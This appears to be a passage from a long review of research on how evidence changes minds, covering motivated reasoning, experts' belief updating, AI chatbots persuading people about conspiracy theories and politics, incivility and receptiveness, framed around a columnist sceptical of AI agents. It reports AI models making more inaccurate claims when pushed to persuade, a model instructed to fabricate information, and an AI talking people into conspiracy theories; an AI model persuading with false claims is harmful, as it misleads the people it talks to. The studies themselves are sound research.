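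In their first experiment, Americans read reasons for and against real ballot proposals and learned which party's supporters tended to back each proposal. Some learned this before reading the reasons and others afterwards. Endorsements from their own party influenced people a good deal, but no more when people saw them before the reasons. One would expect this if people treat their party's support as information about whether a proposal is good.

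The second experiment left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those who argued against. Among people who learned their side before reading it, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing which side they would defend seems to have changed how people read the evidence.

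Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they argue so often. They found little difference between strong and weak partisans, or people with different prior beliefs, so the situation may matter more than the person. This explanation fits the debating results. If it is right, the columnist would be harder to persuade because of her job rather than her intelligence.

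### How experts change their minds

Experts can engage in motivated reasoning too. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan cites research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they wanted its conclusion to be true. But experts have more practice at weighing evidence in their field and more reason to get it right.

Large teams have repeated well-known psychology experiments, and many of the original results did not hold up. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, Alex McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) asked research psychologists about several findings before and after four such projects. The psychologists changed their beliefs in the direction of the new results, by about as much as they had predicted. They did not become more critical of a project when its results went against them, and those with a personal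 stake in a finding seemed no more reluctant than others to give it up.

They still changed their beliefs less than they should have by a Bayesian calculation that assumed they trusted the new results. They may have clung to their old beliefs, or they may not have fully trusted the projects, as with the first reader and the laboratory. A psychologist who thought that a replication team had run an experiment carelessly would be right to change their beliefs less. These psychologists' profession had spent years discussing why findings fail, so other experts may be less willing to change their minds.

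Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found clearer signs of bias among people who design and run aid programmes. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), they asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers how well a programme would work, showed them evaluation results, and asked again. Policymakers changed their estimates more when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, so a small, uncertain study could sway them almost as much as a large one.

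This kind of bias makes people easier to persuade of some things and harder to persuade of others. A policymaker who hopes that a programme works may accept weak evidence that it does. Similarly, a manager who has already paid for AI agents may need little convincing that they work, while a sceptic who hopes they will fail may give too much weight to one bad demonstration.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the longest study of what experts do when they are wrong. He collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. When their forecasts failed, many defended their reasoning. Some said the predicted event had almost happened, or would still happen later. Others blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen, or said they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to overestimate a threat than to underestimate it.

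Any of these defences can be true. Accidents do sometimes change the course of events, and a forecast can be wrong about the date but right about the trend. But experts whose forecasts had failed used these defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true, although a success can be due to luck just as easily as a failure. People who predicted that AI would stall can use the same defences, and so can people who predicted that it would have replaced most office workers by now.

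Tetlock also checked experts against their own standards. He asked some of them in advance how likely various outcomes were if their view of a situation was right, and how likely they were if a rival view was right. From these probabilities, the *t* and *f* of Bayes' theorem, he could calculate how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known. Those who had been wrong generally revised their views less than they should have by their own estimates. Experts who explained most things through one big idea fell further short than those who drew on many.

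This check avoids the dispute over trust because the experts had already said how much the evidence would mean to them. Before opening the fifty records, the columnist could likewise write down how many jobs she would expect managers to accept if her column was right, and how many if it was wrong. If she expected a friendly firm to report 40 successes either way, she would know that she couldn't learn much from the records and could ask for better ones.

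## How far do facts move people who disagree, and for how long?

In most of the experiments described so far, everyone read the same few paragraphs of evidence and changed their views only a little. Since 2024, researchers have used AI models to give each person much more evidence and to respond to that person's reasons for their view. The models argued for a definite conclusion, and on average they changed people's views considerably more.

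### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories as a way to meet needs, such as control or certainty, that facts do not satisfy. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), proposed a simpler reason why corrections fail. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and each has different evidence in mind, so a general rebuttal misses most of it.

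They tested this with much the same design as in their later *Just the Facts*. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, received each person's theory and their evidence for it, then tried to talk them out of the theory in three rounds that took about eight minutes. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the comparison group on a 100-point scale, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. Belief dropped by about 20% of its starting level, for example from 80 to 64. Most people doubted their theory more without giving it up. In the first experiment, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought their theory more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The effect was smaller among people who rated the theory as extremely important to how they saw the world (5.8 points, with a 95% confidence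 interval from 0.3 to 11.4).

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants (1.2%) had named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not reliably fall, which is encouraging, though there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

The exact figures need some caution. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the article, issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, released that September, has 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the article. The overall result is still a fall of about 20%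 that lasted two months, but the more detailed figures above come from the original article. The results also have some independent support. Brendan Nyhan, whose 2010 study made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced them in two experiments of their own.

### Was it the facts?

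An AI model is also polite, patient and something of a novelty, and any of these could have made people more willing to listen. In an experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation. The AI still reduced belief when it kept its answers short, when the researchers asked people to debate it, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when they told it to persuade people without presenting counter-evidence.

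Rand told Nieman Lab that the conversations also worked just as well when the researchers instructed the model to drop its politeness and stick to the facts. It didn't seem to matter who people thought was speaking, either. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) introduced the AI to some people as an AI and to others as a human expert, and found no significant difference in how much it reduced belief (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). The title of a later article, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), suggests that being seen as an AI may even be a handicap, as it describes chatbots reducing these beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

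In another of the eight versions, which bears directly on the advice to leave the conclusion out, the researchers told some people beforehand that the AI was trying to change their minds, and it still did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost about half its effect when people could read its instructions, but the instructions also showed them that it had been told to hide its aim.

The experiment shows that evidence can move people even when they know exactly what they are supposed to conclude and who wants them to conclude it. O'Keefe's meta-analyses suggest the same, since they found a small advantage for messages that state their conclusions. But the experiment doesn't show that openly arguing for a conclusion is better than presenting evidence neutrally, because the AI did about as well when it just supplied facts.

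Conversation does seem to make facts more persuasive, perhaps because people can raise objections and get replies. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested AI conversations with 789 participants in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt had been faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Participants who discussed their theory with an AI believed it less afterwards, by 0.38 standard deviations, than those who had read a fact sheet about the shooting or chatted about something else.

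### A belief that belongs to a party

Giving up a belief shared by a whole political party can feel like disloyalty, so such a belief might be harder to shift than the many conspiracy theories that mean little to a believer's friends. The claim that fraud decides elections had become a party-wide belief among US Republicans, and earlier attempts to correct it had mostly failed. For instance, fact-checks of Trump's claims about the 2020 election did not raise Republicans' confidence in elections.

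Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, suspected that people hadn't received enough information. In the four days before the 2024 election, they gave 871 Republicans a short online course. Half worked through about 24 units on how officials guard ballots, whether non-citizens had voted in 2020, and similar questions. This course examined false claims of fraud by Democrats as well as Republicans. The other half took an equally long course on the three branches of government. Both groups could ask an AI tutor for help and earned money for learning the facts, but not for changing their minds.

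Among those who initially doubted elections, confidence was 14.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than in the comparison group, and belief that the 2020 election had been fair was 15.2 points higher. Confidence in the coming election also rose by 8.5 points across the whole sample, although the course never mentioned that election. The effects persisted two weeks later. By then Trump had won, which gave Republicans less reason to suspect fraud, but both groups had heard the same news.

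The people who knew most about politics moved more than the others, though they should have moved least if people used their knowledge mainly to resist unwelcome facts. People who scored higher on a quiz about the election material also gained more confidence, while quiz scores in the comparison group were unrelated to confidence. This is what one would expect if learning caused the change, but it isn't proof, because how much each person learned wasn't randomly assigned.

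The course differed from earlier corrections in its length, its even-handedness, the payments and the tutor, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It does show that when a short correction fails, this is only weak evidence that facts can't change people's minds. The columnist who dismisses one paragraph about AI agents might respond differently to twenty pages.

### More claims, more persuasion

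Facts might matter less in politics, where opinions depend partly on values. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven each described a strategy, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence.

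The instruction to supply information worked best, moving people by an average of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The second-best strategy beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Two well-regarded strategies did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the other person's values, and deep canvassing, which human visitors developed for doorstep conversations. An AI model following a written description of deep canvassing may not be much like a human visitor, so the deep canvassing result is better evidence about AI models than about the method.

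The researchers then counted how many checkable factual claims, such as "Crime fell by 4% last year", the models made per conversation. They call this measure information density, though others call it claim density. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the models, instructions and training methods in the study, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

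This is suggestive, but the researchers randomly assigned strategies rather than numbers of claims, and a strategy that produces more claims may also produce better organised or more confident arguments. The correlation is also based on averages for a small number of strategies, and its confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Even if the link is causal, the reason for it is unclear. Each claim might add a little, or having more claims might make it more likely that one answers the listener's particular doubt.

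Giving models details about people in advance, such as their initial opinion, age or politics, made the models less than half a point more persuasive. Tailoring could still explain the results on conspiracy theories, because a model in conversation can respond to whatever people tell it and so may not need a profile. In the same experiments, conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

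### Persuasive and less accurate

The extra claims came with lower accuracy. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed to begin with, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

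This doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, more of its claims were inaccurate, but it was not measurably more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't measurably increase persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and then produces worse ones.

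If so, someone with a good case should be able to leave out false claims and lose little persuasive force. This would explain why, in Costello and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to use only accurate arguments weakened its case for conspiracy theories much more than its case against them. The instruction cut the share of plainly false claims in the case for the theories from 23% to 6%, while the case against them already contained few.

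But listeners can't be relied on to notice the difference. In a later study of human and AI persuaders, the share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners felt the speaker had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05).

### A contest with elite debaters

AI models can produce facts faster than anyone can type them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether this speed gives the models an advantage over skilled people. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The debaters spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and several AI models then tried to persuade British adults in text conversations. The adults weren't told whether they were talking to a person or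 an AI.

The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI models wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The researchers therefore ran another round in which the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Forty-three of the debaters returned for it after two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This time the two sides tied, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

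Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75%.

The slower AI also wrote less of everything else, so the tie doesn't isolate the effect of claims. People rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, both by about 12 points, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by about 7 and 6 points. The coaching is also a weak test. It led the debaters to make 54% more claims, yet they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could have been chance. But they had made so few claims before that the increase was only 1.6 claims, which at 0.3 points each would have added about half a point.

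In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own methods, so someone who is good at asking questions might still do well to ask them.

The columnist's reader types no faster than the debaters did, but he can take a week over his letter and attach all fifty records. The contest didn't let the debaters paste in prepared text or write while they waited for a reply. The reader is limited by how much the columnist will read.

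### How long does it last?

The persuasion in these studies lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Subject | Time since the conversation or course | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | All of the effect, as far as the researchers could tell |
| Fairness of US elections | 2 weeks | A clear effect |
| British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
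| British political issues (contest) | 5 to 10 months | AI: 1.9 of 12.9 points; human persuaders: 0.4 of 7.3 points |

The conspiracy result is the most surprising, because persuasion usually fades. The effect was still 12.7 points when Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who didn't answer the later survey had returned to their original belief, so missing answers alone don't explain why it lasted.

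Hackenburg and colleagues carried out the longest follow-up in September 2026, when they contacted the people from their contest again. The AI models' remaining effect of 1.9 points was distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' 0.4 points was not. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, so speed didn't seem to make its effect more fragile. The researchers had thought that opinions formed from a rapid stream of claims might fade sooner because people had less time to question them.

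Some of the difference between the studies must come from the delay, since two months is much shorter than ten. But the political effect had faded more after one month than the conspiracy effect had after two, so the subject may matter as well. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific claims, such as that a shadow in a photograph is impossible, and someone who has learned why the shadow is possible has little reason to forget it. An opinion about tax or immigration also depends on values, party and the week's news, which keep pushing it back to where it was. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of belief directly.

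The columnist's estimate of what agents can do is a belief about facts, so it may be more like the first kind. But she will keep reading about AI, and new stories of agents failing could undo the letter's effect within weeks. Researchers have not yet established whether repeating a conversation makes its effects last. If it does, a correspondent who writes again when he has new records may achieve more than one who puts everything into a single letter.

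### When the source is distrusted

Persuasion sometimes grows with time. Suppose an AI company publishes a detailed test of its agent. The columnist finds the results striking but dismisses them because the company has something to sell. Months later, she still remembers the results but no longer connects them with the company, and they persuade her more than when she first read them. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains that a message and the reason for doubting it gradually separate in memory.

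A distrusted message sometimes becomes more persuasive over time. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found this increase when the arguments and the reason for distrust had both made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger among people who were able or motivated to think about the message, and among those who learned why they should distrust it only after reading it. A specialist columnist is both able and motivated, so good evidence from a company she distrusts may still persuade her later.

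But the sleeper effect doesn't make the columnist's beliefs more accurate. If she was right to discount the company's results, she will be wrong to stop discounting them later, and forgetting where a claim came from can make a false claim persuasive again as easily as a true one. An honest persuader who has a stake in the matter should therefore say so at the start. This probably weakens any later sleeper effect, but it lets the columnist weigh the evidence properly as she reads.

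Distrust also weakens persuasion in the short run. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an AI model was up to 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive to people whom researchers had led to see it as politically biased. These people were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A persuader who can choose between sources therefore does better to use one the sceptic already trusts than to hope she will forget.

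When someone has already accepted bad evidence, it seems to help to explain exactly what was wrong with it. After an AI model had talked people into a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them that it had misled them, then had each of its false claims rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the AI persuaded them. Belief was measured straight after the correction, so a later sleeper effect is still possible, but people who know why each claim is false have more to remember than a general warning about the source.

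### Changing a belief and changing what someone does

People can accept evidence without changing what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compares opinions with actions. AI models encouraged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and a signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

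The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 in the second, which compared eight strategies. With so few approaches compared, these results can't rule out a moderate link. Still, an instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

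The worst of the eight still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies, so information did get people to act. But it had no advantage over other approaches, such as helping people plan when and how they would act. The kind of fact may matter too. In the last experiment of the debating study, an AI told people what a gift to Save the Children would achieve, and they gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a comparison group did. Professional fundraisers increased donations by only about 7 pence. But the researchers tried no other AI strategy there, so the facts may not have been the reason.

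Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A sceptic is in the first group, so if the columnist's correspondent wants a printed correction as well as a change of mind, he may have to ask for the correction and make it easy to write.

### Sceptics with more at stake

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were ordinary adults who had signed up for paid online surveys. They had agreed to spend ten minutes or more on the subject, nobody they knew was watching, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. None of the experiments tested specialists on their own subject, public figures, or people whose careers depend on a belief.

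A specialist may have heard most of the facts already. In the petition experiments, people changed their opinions more in versions of the conversation where they felt they had learned more (*r* = 0.87 in the first experiment), but a list of results that the columnist has already written about would teach her very little. She may also know more than the person trying to persuade her, whereas the AI models usually knew more than their listeners. The evidence against most conspiracy theories is overwhelming, but where the evidence is mixed, as it may be for auditors even if it is clear for programmers, the same amount of argument should move a careful person less.

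A public figure also has a reputation to protect. The people whose conspiracy theory mattered most to them moved by 5.8 points, about a third to a half of the average effects, and they had not spent years defending it under their own names. A columnist who changes her mind may have to explain herself to readers who liked her old view and to editors who hired her for it.

Some results give reason for hope. The Republicans who knew most about politics moved more than the rest, and the psychologists in McDiarmid's study revised their beliefs about well-known findings even when they had a personal stake in them. The persuaders in the contest were all strangers to their listeners, so someone the columnist already knows and trusts might do better. But the columnist's reader can't tell from these experiments how many points his letter will move her, or whether she will get as far as the attachment.

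## What does disrespect do to an argument?

Fifty records can't change the columnist's mind if the covering letter makes her throw them away. Her correspondent might be rude about her column, claim to know why she really wrote it, or assume that she doesn't know her subject. Any of these makes it harder for her to agree, because by agreeing she would seem to accept the insult too.

| What he does | What he might write | What she would seem to admit by agreeing |
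|---|---|---|
| **Uses rude words** | "Your column was idiotic." | She published something idiotic |
| **Alleges a bad motive** | "You're in denial because agents threaten your job." | She deceived herself or her readers |
| **Presumes ignorance** | "You obviously haven't tried a recent agent." | She wrote about something she hadn't tried |

Rude words also make people angry, and they can do so without freedom-threatening language. "Your column was idiotic" doesn't tell a columnist what to believe, for example. In one experiment, people joined an online discussion in which everyone but one opponent agreed with them. A rude opponent left them angrier and more certain of their views than a civil one did.

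If someone trying to persuade a sceptical columnist guesses wrongly about her motives or knowledge, he gives her a reason to trust him less. If he confidently says she hasn't tried the new agents, and she spent last week testing one, she knows he is wrong and may reasonably wonder how carefully he kept his records. He could avoid this by asking what she has tried. An accusation of denial is harder for her to answer, because a columnist who was in denial would also deny it.

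### Experiments on rudeness

The largest experiments suggest that rudeness affects opinions less than one might expect. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, had 3,226 Americans read invented social media discussions about a vaccine or genetically modified food. One person spread misinformation, and in most versions another corrected it. The researchers made comments hostile by adding swear words, insults and capital letters without changing the argument.

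Compared with no correction, a neutral correction improved attitudes to the vaccine or food by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, and a hostile one improved them by 0.39. When the researchers compared the two directly, hostility reduced the effect on attitudes by 0.13 standard deviations. It reduced the effect on people's intentions by only 0.08, which could have been due to chance. Hostile misinformation did nearly as much harm as polite misinformation.

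Hostility damaged the speaker's image much more than the speaker's persuasiveness. Readers rated hostile corrections 0.80 standard deviations lower for competence, yet moved almost as far towards them as towards non-hostile ones. Schmid and Werner suggest that hostility may have offsetting advantages, such as making a speaker seem authentic or holding readers' attention. But their participants were watching strangers quarrel, whereas the columnist would be reading an insult to herself.

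*Uncivil yet persuasive?* (Vargiu, Nai and Valli, 2024) came closer to her situation, because many of its participants read an attack on an opinion they held. In Switzerland, 1,340 people read an online discussion about a topic such as the burden of proof in cases of sexual assault. In the United States, about 1,800 read posts by an invented candidate about parental consent for teenagers' gender transitions. The rude and polite versions made the same main argument, but the rude ones called other views insane or "bullshit", while the polite ones acknowledged that people might disagree.

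Rudeness made no reliable difference to how much people changed their opinions, even among those who had disagreed with the message beforehand. In the American experiment, though, 74% of people didn't change their answer, so there was little change for tone to affect. The average may also hide opposite reactions, since rude messages did relatively better with Americans who distrusted political elites or scored low on agreeableness. People don't agree on what is rude, as Vargiu, Nai and Garzia argue in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, so the columnist's reader could offend her with a sentence he thinks is merely frank.

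Rudeness has a larger effect on how people judge an argument. *Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion* (Popan, Coursey and colleagues, 2019) found that rudeness made political opponents' arguments seem much less rational. Popan told PsyPost that name-calling has this effect even when someone is making good points. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the other results. People in the death penalty experiments criticised studies but still moved towards the studies' conclusions, and readers may respond to a rude letter in the same way.

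Disrespect may do more harm later, when the columnist decides whether to read a second letter. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* reports that rudeness made people less interested in hearing more from politicians, even those in their own party. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* describes an experiment in which 3,231 British and American adults received replies to their views on the issue most important to them. Respectful replies left participants more open to other viewpoints than disrespectful ones did, and replies based on evidence left them more open than emotional ones did.

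A few results favour rudeness. Garcia‐Marques, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *The Dr. House Effect*, found in three experiments that a skincare message from a dermatologist was more persuasive when it was insulting. But each experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and two of them randomly assigned whole school classes rather than individuals. When the message came from a non-expert, politeness was more persuasive in the first two experiments and made no clear difference in the third. These non-expert results are more relevant to the columnist, who has no reason yet to regard her correspondent as an expert.

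Attacks on motives can also sway onlookers. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and 199 other adults scientific claims, each accompanied by an attack on the evidence, on the scientist, or on both. Attacks on the scientist seemed to do as much damage as attacks on the evidence. A real conflict of interest is a fair reason for caution, as it was for the reader who distrusted the AI laboratory. But calling someone a "grifter" is effective whether or not the accusation is true, so its success with an audience doesn't show that the accuser is right.

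### Wording that shows a willingness to engage

Arguing respectfully takes more than avoiding insults. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to recognise language that shows people their opponent is thinking about what they said. They used the results to recommend acknowledging the other person's view, pointing out areas of agreement, hedging claims, and saying what is true rather than what isn't. For example, the columnist's reader could write, "I agree that many demonstrations of agents hide the failures. I think these records give a fuller picture, at least for software."

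When writers followed the recipe, others rated their messages as more persuasive and were keener to work with them. Rating a message as persuasive doesn't necessarily mean that it changed the reader's mind. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively also received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them, though the more receptive editors may have differed in other ways.

In a later experiment on disagreements about COVID-19 vaccines, people trained to be receptive were no more or less persuasive than people told to be as persuasive as possible, but their partners were more interested in hearing their views on other topics. People who had received the training and knew that their partner had too were 50% more willing to discuss vaccines. Receptiveness can also spread to the other side, according to *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological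 conflict*. For someone who hopes to exchange several letters with a columnist, these effects may matter more than a small gain in immediate persuasion.

People are poor judges of their own receptiveness. Yeomans and his co-authors had government executives discuss contentious policies, and those whom the algorithm and their partners rated as receptive were considered better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of themselves didn't predict this. People who try to sound receptive without training also tend to become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. The columnist's reader could easily write a courteous letter that ignores her argument, so he would do well to ask a friend who shares her doubts to read it first.

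### Listening on the doorstep

Political campaigners have tried a slower approach called deep canvassing. A canvasser asks a voter about a subject such as immigration, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that one such ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

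Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, then tested what happens without the stories. The three experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, some voters heard only arguments in favour of unauthorised immigrants, while others had the same conversation with an exchange of stories added. The arguments alone had no measurable effect, while the full conversation had an effect of only 0.08 standard deviations, which lasted at least four months. In Funder and Ozer's picture of two groups of 100, that is roughly 52 people in one group against 48 in the other. The effects in the other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, were 0.08 and 0.04.

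Kalla and Broockman's further study, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), tested several ways of using stories separately. The results supported what they call perspective-getting, in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the group concerned, but left open whether the persuader's listening mattered. *Listen for a change?* (2025), by Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Roni Porat, tested this by having trained persuaders talk to people about immigration by video. Hearing a story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Attentive, non-judgmental listening made people think better of the persuader but didn't make the story more persuasive.

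Asking questions instead of arguing doesn't seem to help much either. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, some people talked to an AI model that argued directly and others to one that used motivational interviewing, a counselling method based on open questions. The differences between the methods were generally too small to distinguish from chance, whether people started with a liberal, conservative or neutral view on the issue.

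Deep canvassing is also a doubtful model for a dispute about AI agents. The experiments measured attitudes to groups of people, and a personal story is relevant evidence about those. The columnist would learn less from a story about one successful agent than from the fifty records. Arguments failed on the doorstep, but that doesn't show she would ignore the records, since Republicans who took the course on elections did change their beliefs about facts.

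### Making it easier to be wrong

Self-affirmation is an exercise meant to make unwelcome evidence less threatening. Before reading the evidence, people write for a few minutes about a value that matters to them, such as friendship. In theory, someone who has just remembered that she is a good friend can more easily accept that she was wrong about the death penalty. In 2000 Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported that the exercise made people less biased when they judged evidence against their views.

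Results since then have been mixed. A 2015 meta-analysis of health research by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that self-affirmation made people slightly more willing to accept unwelcome messages (0.17 standard deviations). It has done worse in politics. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2022) brought together studies in which several research teams tested different versions of the exercise on policy attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy theories and dislike of the other party. The teams consistently found little effect.

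The columnist's reader can't set her a writing exercise. He could praise her earlier work, but praise is a different treatment, and she may take it for flattery if he doesn't mean it.

### When the belief is public

Even if the letter is polite, the columnist risks her standing with her readers and editor by changing her position, and anyone can search her old columns for what she used to say.

A 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard gives direct evidence that committing to a view makes people slower to abandon it. Students judged the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own judgements gave in to the group much less often than those who hadn't. This was true whether they expected to hand in their answers or throw them away, so writing something down may matter even without an audience.

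The committed students were also right. Commitment protected them from a mistaken majority, and it may protect a columnist from a fashionable mistake. It becomes a problem when she keeps her position after the evidence changes.

In an experiment published in 1989, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger told some people that they would have to justify their opinions to someone else. Those who had already stated their opinions mostly thought of ways to defend them, while those who hadn't, and didn't know what their audience thought, considered more sides of the question. But the first group had committed themselves only minutes earlier and could change their minds without consequence, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly ten years of columns would commit the columnist to a view.

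Income can bias commentators for or against AI. The software consultant behind the blog Ludicity, who is known for a rant against AI, says he could easily become a millionaire by agreeing whenever a client asked for AI. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* claims that some sceptics have suffered severe career damage. Both sources are sceptics describing their own side, but their accounts suggest that doubting AI isn't always the comfortable choice.

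### Two quarrels about AI

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton published an essay in Platformer called *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who, like him, think it is "real and dangerous". His evidence included the 300 million people then using ChatGPT each week, a list of ten things AI had done that year, and GPT-4's ability to answer questions that the psychologist Gary Marcus had used to expose the flaws of earlier models. But he also accused the first camp of taking "phony comfort" in the idea that AI would soon disappear.

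In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus agreed that governments should prepare for more dangerous AI, in case he was wrong about its progress slowing. He already held that view, so Newton hadn't persuaded him. He objected that he had never called AI fake and that he expected human-level AI eventually, though not soon and not by scaling up existing models. His public doubts, which went back to 1992, had brought him ridicule and hate mail rather than comfort. He also complained that Newton gave him no credit for what he had foreseen, which suggests how much a written record can matter to its author.

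Marcus did answer the evidence about GPT-4, arguing that a model can learn the answer to a published question without overcoming the weakness that the question exposed. Researchers could test that by giving models new questions of the same kind. But much of his reply was about how Newton had described him and other sceptics, and he would have had less of that to dispute if the essay had left out the camps and the "phony comfort".

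Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, sorted sceptics into eight groups, with Marcus in a category of his own. The groups included cognitive scientists, teachers, artists and people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Riley asked whether each group thought AI was fake or that it sucked, and answered no for seven and "kind of" for one. He is a sceptic and a friend of Marcus, so he isn't a neutral judge. Even so, a persuader who answers the wrong group will leave the others unmoved. Newton still thought his description fair, according to *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a later post on Marcus's newsletter.

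In June 2025 the software developer Thomas Ptacek was blunter in an essay titled "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts". In passages quoted by Willison (2025), he called these friends some of the smartest people he knows, then said that their arguments are "unserious" and that talented people are, "out of spite", doing work AI already does better. He also told programmers who had tried and failed to use AI six months earlier that they weren't doing what serious users now did.

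Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* objected most strongly to that last point. The writer accepted that AI might have improved so quickly that sceptics who had been right six months earlier were now wrong. But he said enthusiasts had sounded just as certain then, and he questioned why anyone should trust their certainty now. He asked for a demonstration instead.

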